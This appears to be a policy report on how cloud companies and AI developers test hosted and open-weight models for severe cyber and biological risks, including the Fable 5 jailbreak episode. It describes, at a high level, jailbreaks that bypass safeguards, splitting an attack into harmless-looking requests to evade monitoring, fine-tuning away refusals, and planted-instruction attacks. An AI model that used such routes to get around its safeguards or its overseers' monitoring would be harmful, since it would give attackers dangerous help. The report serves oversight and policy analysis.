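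Meta's framework is clearer about open models than about models Meta did not train. Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its new standards would apply to all its frontier deployments, open or closed. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published at the same time, promises a safety report for each "closed or open" frontier release, and an update if a closed model later becomes open. Events that require a report include training a new model from scratch and making major changes to an existing Meta model. Hosting or modifying someone else's model is not listed, though the list is not exhaustive. The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework has since replaced this version. Whether hosted models are covered will matter more if Meta starts hosting other companies' models through its planned cloud business.

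OpenAI applies its governance framework to legally covered models "that OpenAI has deployed externally", and to some internal uses. That wording could include another developer's model, but elsewhere the company refers to "our frontier models", and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "our models". OpenAI has no well-known business hosting other developers' models, so the ambiguity has little practical effect for now. The same is true of SpaceXAI and its Risk Management Framework.

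The table shows how far each framework reaches. "Not stated" means that the company gives no clear rule for that kind of model.

| Company and version | Own closed models | Own open models | Third-party models it modifies | Third-party models it hosts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | If a frontier law covers them | If a frontier law covers them | If fine-tuning exceeds one third of the base's compute | No |
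| Amazon | Frontier models | Frontier models | Not stated | No |
| Google, April 2026 | If near or above Google's other models | If near or above Google's other models | Not stated | No |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | General scoring, with extra steps for frontier models | General scoring, with extra steps for frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, April 2026 | Frontier models | Frontier models | Not among the listed triggers | Not among the listed triggers |
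| OpenAI, May 2026 | If a frontier law covers them | If a frontier law covers them | Not stated | Not stated |

### Is the developer's own testing enough?

The main argument for leaving hosted models out of these frameworks is that the developer knows its model best. Much of the testing they describe is hard for anyone else to do. Microsoft screens its own models during training. Meta typically tests a version without safety measures, and the host of a closed model may never receive such a version. If every cloud company repeated the same weapons tests, scarce specialists would also spend much of their time on duplicate work.

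The developer's safety framework may already cover a hosted model. OpenAI's promises about GPT-6 Cyber, for example, should hold whether customers buy it from OpenAI or from Amazon. If the developer has a serious framework, the host can reasonably rely mainly on the developer's tests, as long as it reads the results.

The argument fails when the developer has no framework. At the end of 2025, METR compared twelve companies, including Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Yet Amazon offers Chinese models through its cloud, and Nvidia has hosted DeepSeek-R1. If a model's developer has no framework and the host's framework covers only the host's own models, no company has publicly promised to test that model for severe risks. This gap matters especially for companies that back both open and closed models, because a wide choice of open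 models is part of what they sell.

The argument from knowledge is also weaker for open-weight models. A host cannot test such a model during pre-training, but it has the weights and can do much of the other testing. It can even fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, as Microsoft does in its deeper assessments. Meta already plans to test models it did not train. It compares each new frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models, which can include other companies' models, and evaluates those too. Meta does this to put its own results in context, but a host could use the same kind of test to decide which models to offer.

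Google argues that some safeguards bring much less benefit unless the whole industry adopts them. A cloud company, unlike a single developer, could help by requiring every developer in its catalogue to publish test results. Refusing to list a popular open model might achieve little, since people could download it elsewhere, but the requirement would have more influence on developers who need a large cloud company's computers and customers.

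### What the general programmes add

The companies also have responsible-AI programmes broader than their frontier frameworks. Microsoft says its programme covers all the AI models and systems it develops and deploys, which could well include hosted ones. The narrow scope of the frameworks would matter less if such programmes dealt with severe risks, which would require either a threshold for dangerous abilities or a stated condition for refusing to host a model.

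In its April 2025 report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, Microsoft explained how it classifies risks. "Restricted uses" of AI are subject to specific limits. "Sensitive uses" could seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities, and teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about them. "Unsupported uses" are those that Microsoft did not design or evaluate a system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Product teams also test their own systems for faults, and an independent group of experts tests models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk.

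These measures may well catch problems in a hosted model. But unlike a capability threshold, the three categories describe how people use AI rather than what a model can do. A general-purpose model could help with a weapon even if every customer signed up for an ordinary purpose. In the same answer, Microsoft addressed severe risks by referring to its Frontier Governance Framework and gave no separate threshold for other models.

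Microsoft's 2026 framework divides the work in much the same way. It covers risks to national security or large-scale public safety, and the broader programme covers the rest. Microsoft also forbids customers from using its generative AI services to inflict harm. It can act against customers who break this rule, but the rule is not a test of whether to offer a model.

Amazon makes a similar distinction in its framework, describing its general programme as controlling risks across eight dimensions of responsible AI but writing that severe frontier risks "require specialized evaluation methods and safeguards". If that is true of Amazon's own models, it is hard to see why general checks would be enough for an equally capable model from another developer. Google claims more for its general practices, which it says address other risks as well as the severe ones. But the capability levels in its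 framework, and the approvals that depend on them, are for Google's models.

A host may still refuse a dangerous model or run checks it has never promised, but no published rule requires it to. Microsoft's grading table is the clearest example. A model graded low or medium may go to customers under the general programme, while one graded high or critical needs further review and safeguards. The general programme is meant to take over only after grading has shown that a model is safe enough, but an unmodified outside model can reach customers without being graded.

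## What checks do cloud companies run on outside models?

Cloud companies check some outside models before offering them, but how thoroughly varies by model, and they leave much of the work to customers. Microsoft tested xAI's Grok 4 for weeks in 2025 and published an unfavourable result. Amazon added six open-weight models in one day in February 2026 and did not mention safety when it announced them. Amazon also stores what customers send to some closed models to look for misuse, but does not require this for open-weight models.

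### The path through a catalogue

A cloud company first selects a model to host, and executives can be in a hurry to do so. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) cites a report by The Verge that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sped up the testing and release of DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's cloud. Nadella later pushed to have xAI's Grok 3 ready in time for a company conference.

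A model file can carry hidden malicious code, so a careful host scans it to check that it is safe to load on a server. The scan cannot show whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack, so the host also needs safety tests, in which people or programs try to get harmful answers out of the model.

The host then publishes a page describing the model and its limits, often called a model card, and sets terms of use. For a managed service, the host also filters requests, monitors for abuse and, if necessary, removes customers or the model.

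Amazon also lets customers upload their own model weights to Bedrock. According to Amazon, thousands of customers had already deployed versions of DeepSeek R1 this way by the time it offered the model ready-made on Bedrock in 2025. Any tests Amazon runs when choosing models for its catalogue might not cover the uploaded copies.

Many of these steps protect the customer from the model. A bank that builds a chatbot, for example, wants a filter because an offensive answer would embarrass the bank. But someone who wants the model's help to attack the bank will not switch on an optional filter. Safety frameworks deal mainly with this kind of deliberate misuse, so it matters a great deal whether a customer can skip a check.

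### DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 at Microsoft

DeepSeek R1 reached Microsoft's catalogue unusually fast, and Çıtak called its listing a new benchmark for efficiency on Microsoft's cloud. Grok 4 took much longer. xAI introduced it in July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on the social network X. The posts caused considerable concern at Microsoft, which was preparing to list the new model. Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack a system to find its faults, tested Grok 4 throughout July. One source called some of the team's first reports "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a few customers instead of a general release.

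In August, Çıtak thought a broad release of Grok 4 was unlikely soon, but Microsoft had a public page for it by September. In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that it had worked closely with xAI for a month and run safety tests and compliance checks on the model. It told customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". It also turned on its content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default and included it in the price.

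Microsoft was blunter on its catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4* (2025). Its evaluators had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models they had evaluated among those Microsoft sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Microsoft added that its filter might not cover every kind of harm Grok 4 could produce, so customers should run their own evaluations before using the model in a product.

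Microsoft's handling of Grok 4 is good evidence that a host can add to a developer's own testing. Microsoft's framework did not clearly require it to test an unmodified outside model, yet it tested Grok 4, held it back for weeks and published an embarrassing result about a supplier. This is weaker evidence of how Microsoft treats outside models in general, because Grok 4, unlike most models, arrived just after a public scandal that made the risk to Microsoft's reputation obvious. Grok 4 did worse than its peers, but Microsoft still sold it, with a filter and a warning. Microsoft did not name a score that would have kept the model out of the catalogue, either in the launch post or on the model's page.

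### What the safety scores and usage terms do

Microsoft publishes safety scores for Grok 4 on a separate tab of the model's page and in a chart that lets customers weigh safety against other qualities. It also promised in the launch post to release new scores as it continued to harden the model. Such scores typically measure how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed set of requests, with or without a jailbreak.

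That helps customers choose between models, but it doesn't measure what a model is able to do, which is what Microsoft's safety framework grades. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with a weapon but gives expert help on the last one would be more dangerous than a model that answers all 100 with useless information, yet it would get the better safety score. In its warning about Grok 4, Microsoft did not mention results for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

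Customers take on more of the work under the usage terms. Microsoft sets extra terms, which vary by developer, for some of the outside models it sells directly. Customers who use Grok must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI itself can enforce. Customers who use Meta's Llama models agree not to use them for military, nuclear or espionage purposes, or for anything else that risks death or injury.

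Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, requires the most of its customers. A customer must either filter the images for unlawful content or review them before distributing them. The customer must also monitor its own users for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and the customer gives up the right to sue Black Forest Labs over inadequate content filtering. The quality of the checks then depends on the company that builds the final product, which may be a small firm that has never done such work.

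The terms can also hinder customers' own testing. Customers may not bypass the moderation mechanisms in Mistral's models or perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" on them. Mistral probably wants to keep attackers away from its technology, and most ordinary evaluations would not break the rule. But a customer can hardly test how well a model resists jailbreaks without trying to bypass its safeguards. If hosts expect customers to do the safety testing, the terms need an exception for it.

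### Amazon's six open-weight models

On 10 February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, added six models from Chinese developers to Bedrock: DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next and two versions of GLM 4.7. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), covers their performance, their low cost and the new software that runs them, but contains nothing about safety tests, known weaknesses or filters.

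Amazon may have tested the models without mentioning it, since the announcement is only a few paragraphs long. But it did bring up testing a year earlier, when it launched DeepSeek R1 on Bedrock and "strongly" recommended that customers use its evaluation tools and Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that can block offensive or explicit content, remove personal data and enforce rules that the customer writes.

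Customers had to set up Guardrails for R1 themselves, whereas Microsoft had its filter running on Grok 4 from the start. Unlike a default filter, an optional one misses customers who never think about safety. It also misses anyone who intends to misuse the model.

AWS also wrote that the new software "simplifies and expedites onboarding of new models". Faster engineering is useful, but it also puts pressure on safety testing. If it takes two months to prepare a model for customers, three weeks of safety tests can run alongside without delaying the launch. If preparation takes two days, the same tests account for almost all of the delay, and a manager who wants to match a rival's catalogue has a stronger reason to cut them.

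### What Bedrock stores, and for which models

AWS may run automated checks for misuse on any Bedrock model, and it looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images, which it can block and report. For a few models, it also keeps the content that passes through. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules:

- For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps exchanges that an automated classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days.
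- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps every exchange for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones.
- For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, AWS makes an explicit exception and does not require storage. It lists no other open-weight model among those that do.

By late November, AWS had extended the Claude rule to Fable 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock rejects requests to these Claude models unless the customer has agreed to storage and human review, although some large customers can get an exemption.

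AWS reviews customers' content only when a model's developer makes this a condition of access. Anthropic introduced such a condition because Claude Mythos 5 was substantially more capable than earlier models and some of its abilities could be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. The policy also affected Claude customers on Google's and Microsoft's clouds whose data had not previously been stored. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 are exempt from the requirement, so a closed model is not automatically subject to review.

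A developer that publishes its weights has much less power to set such a condition. It could write one into its licence, but a host that already has the weights does not depend on the developer for access. Amazon applies its strictest monitoring when suppliers demand it, so an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities as a closed one could go without it.

Suppose a customer splits a cyberattack into fifty requests that each look harmless. If the customer uses Fable 5.2, AWS can review up to 30 days of exchanges and may spot the pattern. If the customer uses an open-weight model, AWS may still catch a single suspicious request as it arrives, but it may have no record of the other forty-nine. AWS can ask customers about suspected violations and suspend those who break the rules or do not reply, but with less stored evidence it will have fewer reasons to ask. Even if AWS suspends the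 customer, the model stays in the catalogue.

Many would-be attackers lack the hardware or skill to run the most capable open-weight models themselves, because those models are very large. Strict monitoring of open-weight models on Bedrock would at least make these attackers find another host, though it might just move the misuse elsewhere.

Monitoring also annoys legitimate customers. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days, with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the data had stayed within AWS for all earlier models. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had given no warning and that anyone with a suitable access key could change the data-sharing setting for a whole account before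 the security team knew. AWS has since taken over the reviews and no longer shares the content with Anthropic. After such complaints, a host is unlikely to choose to store exchanges with open-weight models when no supplier asks it to.

### What independent testers found

Government institutes and independent evaluators tested several leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026, including newer versions of some that Amazon had added in February. The most detailed public test is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, rather than using Z.ai's service or a cloud company's.

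CAISI first measured what the model could do. In one benchmark, ExploitBench, it gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and scored how far the model got towards a working attack. In another, it set difficult hacking puzzles. For these tests, it switched off the closed models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide their abilities.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score (%) | Hacking puzzles solved (%) |
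|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the best closed models. CAISI rated its cyber abilities as equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI then tested GLM-5.2's own safeguards with 30 openly malicious questions. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no openly malicious purpose, each up to 300 messages long. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It resisted all 31 public attacks that CAISI tried, which aimed to hijack it through instructions planted in emails,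 calendars or documents.

These results show how much harmful help someone could get through prompts alone, without fine-tuning away the model's refusals.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article does not specify whether SaferAI tested bare weights or a hosted service. CAISI did record refusals, but it found none when it set tasks, as SaferAI did. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so a host cannot rely on the developer's promises either.

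In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and got as far on the network as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI is less sure of the network result, because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its simulated networks have no defenders.

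Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI tried again. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched or trailed. AISI did not access the open models through their developers' services, but it did not report whether it ran the weights itself or used another host.

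Newer open models already outperform the ones in these tests. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint preliminary test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI found that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2. Moonshot had said it would release the weights publicly at the end of July, so the institutes probably had some other form of access.

The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could start long, multi-stage attacks but not finish any. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its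 predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The most critical assessment of GLM-5.3's safeguards came from Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic gains if customers distrust open models, but the finding is consistent with what the institutes and SaferAI saw in GLM-5.2.

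Cloud hosts lack data on how well their own filters work with these models. CAISI warned that hosted services might give different results from the ones it published, especially on safeguards. Microsoft or Amazon could measure this by running CAISI's ten exploit tasks on its own service, once with the default settings and once with every available filter on. If the model still never refused and the filters never triggered, the host would know that an ordinary customer could get the same help from its catalogue as from the bare weights, without needing hardware to run them.

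## What happened when Amazon reported a weakness in a model it hosted?

In June 2026, Amazon warned US officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model it had started selling two days earlier. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide for 19 days. Amazon's report helped take a model off the market, whereas Microsoft had only warned its customers about Grok 4. Amazon's safety framework did not require the company to test Fable 5.

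### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests. AWS offered Fable 5 to customers from the first day (AWS, 2026).

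Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's researchers found a narrower weakness that let them get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

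*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the weakness. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

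It is unclear whom Amazon told first and whose idea the test was. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reported that Amazon went to the government before it told Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the government deserves some of the credit for what looks like Amazon's own initiative.

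Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide use.

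Talks in Washington reached a deadlock on 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### Amazon's four roles

Amazon had reasons to keep quiet both as a host and as an investor. It earned money whenever a customer used Fable 5 on Bedrock. It was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with $13 billion invested since 2023 and plans for as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had confidentially filed on 1 June to go public, so a scandal that month could have been especially expensive for shareholders such as Amazon.

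Competition with Anthropic looks like a weak motive for Amazon. Trouble for Anthropic might have sent some customers to Amazon's own Nova models, but Amazon had far more at stake in Anthropic's success.

Amazon's fourth role, as a supplier to government, is a more plausible influence. Amazon sells cloud services to public agencies, and a spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". The company could have lost officials' trust if attackers had used the weakness and officials had then learned that Amazon knew about it. Amazon continued to do business with Anthropic after the report. In September, it began offering the next version, Fable 5.1, on GovCloud, its cloud service for US government work (AWS, 2026).

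Amazon may simply have been alarmed. It was among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos models to find flaws in its own software, so its security staff knew what the underlying model could do. The company has not explained its reasons, and its spokesperson declined to discuss its conversations with governments.

### How serious was the weakness?

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks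 thought the refusal was inconsistent with Anthropic's claim to be a safety company.

Officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. They also describe press reports that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the 111 the administration had approved. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was therefore already considering these controls when it received Amazon's report, and the same report about another company's model might have led to a much milder response.

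Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It believed that Amazon had got the model to answer requests within this margin but had not reached its dangerous abilities. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

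Outside experts who commented on Amazon's report mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Kahn (2026). They argued that defenders needed the model and that others could do similar work.

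Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass had let through. The officials seem to have cared more about what the model could do without its safeguards, since one told Axios that only models at Mythos's level posed this kind of threat. On Anthropic's question, the public evidence strongly favours the company. The officials' worry was still reasonable, because a minor bypass can be an early sign of a more serious one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The possibility of a more serious bypass was a reason for more testing, but it did not clearly justify a worldwide shutdown with a few hours' notice.

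### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it with the government's help and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, though Anthropic did not publish how many. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

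When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get similar help unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also block the request. This fallback makes sense if the aim is to keep people away from abilities that only Mythos has, but it also suggests that the original finding posed little extra danger.

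Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test both the abilities and the safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
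- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The export order he had sent on 12 June required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the order was "a de-facto licensing regime".

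Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole", as well as to customers, when it releases models. She thought the most important purpose of the new models' safeguards was to prevent adversaries from using them for deep vulnerability research. Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve Fable 5's protections, and Herzog believed that, with those protections, the model gave adversaries no significant new abilities.

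In her post, Herzog did not mention Amazon's report to officials, promise to test other models in the same way, or name a result that would make Amazon refuse a model. The post is the closest Amazon came to a public policy on outside models during the episode, but it adds no commitment that a customer could hold the company to.

### A shared scale for safeguard failures

The dispute lasted so long partly because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to score four things and add up the results:

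| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public or very easy to find |

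If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had helped someone find the flaw before any other tool could. The same output today would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, since every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Reviewers may raise a score if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. The draft does not settle who decides when a developer and a host disagree, which was the main difficulty in June. CNAS proposed that government bodies decide. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate the risk.

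The scale has made little visible progress since July. Anthropic's page still called it an early draft in late November, and there is no sign that the companies have agreed on a final version. But Anthropic has opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers do not have to sign a secrecy agreement, and they may report the same technique to other affected companies, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether.

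### Can hosts be relied on as a check?

Amazon showed that a host can find a weakness that a developer's own testers missed or left open, and may report it even when the host has billions of dollars invested in the developer. Amazon did this even though its framework covers only models it developed itself. But it never promised to do such tests, so it can stop whenever they become inconvenient.

The test also came too late to be a condition of sale, because Fable 5 was already on Bedrock when Amazon's researchers reported the problem. Anthropic, not Amazon, eventually switched the model off. A bank or hospital that assumed Amazon had finished its checks before selling the model would have been wrong.

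One case also can't show how often hosts report the weaknesses they find. If a host tells only the developer, or nobody, the public will probably never hear of it. Amazon's motives were mixed, its chief executive happened to be on a call with the White House, and the government may have asked for the test. In other circumstances, another host with the same finding might have acted differently.

The outcome could discourage hosts from reporting weaknesses. Amazon lost a product for almost three weeks, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. The next host may tell only the developer. That would be better than what happened in June if the weakness is minor, but if it is serious, officials might not learn of a danger that the developer is slow to fix.

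Reports like this will also tend to be about the best-protected models, because researchers can bypass a safeguard only if the model has one, and a weakness in a heavily guarded model is newsworthy. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, but the export order did not affect Kimi K2.7. Amazon had been selling an earlier Kimi model since February and has not disclosed whether it ran the same test on that model.

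### Why the remedy would fail for downloadable weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and bring it back with a new classifier because it had never released the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the order arrived. Amazon could have closed its hosted service and removed the listing, but the downloaded copies would have kept working without the classifier. A scale for rating jailbreaks would also have been of little use, since users could have removed the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

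CNAS lists four ways to deal with a dangerous jailbreak in the model: patching it, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off public access. All four require that someone still controls the model. Its other suggestion, strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target, would work for open-weight models too, but it takes time.

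A host's warning about an open-weight model is therefore most useful before the developer publishes the weights. The host can test the model before then only if the developer gives it early access. Otherwise, the developer has to find the problem in its own tests.

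## Do a company's open-weight models face the same tests as its closed ones?

Companies usually publish fewer tests for severe risks on their open-weight models than on their closed ones, although the open models need harder tests. The best-documented exception is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result. Google, xAI and Alibaba published much less about their open models that year. Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open models, kept its new flagship closed in April 2026 and has since opened only models weaker than its best.

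### Why an open release needs a different test

When a company tests a closed model, it can count the model's refusals and filters as part of the product. Neither is reliable once users have the weights, so the developer of an open model needs to know what the model could do after someone hostile has retrained it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, distinguishes two kinds of hostile retraining. An attacker may only remove the model's refusals, which exposes abilities it already has. A more ambitious attacker may also train the model further in a dangerous subject, which can add new abilities. Someone who improves a model's biology or hacking skills for honest reasons can have the same effect by accident.

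Testing only the released version of a model can miss dangerous abilities. When Wallace and colleagues gave the released gpt-oss a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, it scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. They report that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by how often the released model refused. That method would have made gpt-oss look perfectly safe on these questions.

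Crossing a capability threshold also has different consequences for open and closed models. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI can still sell a closed model at that level if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, but an open model has to stay below High even after someone retrains it to cause harm.

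### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*, this was one of several delays for testing and refinement before the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

The researchers played the part of an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods and covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in the Preparedness Framework. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the framework's High threshold and that a modest amount of extra training would not change that.

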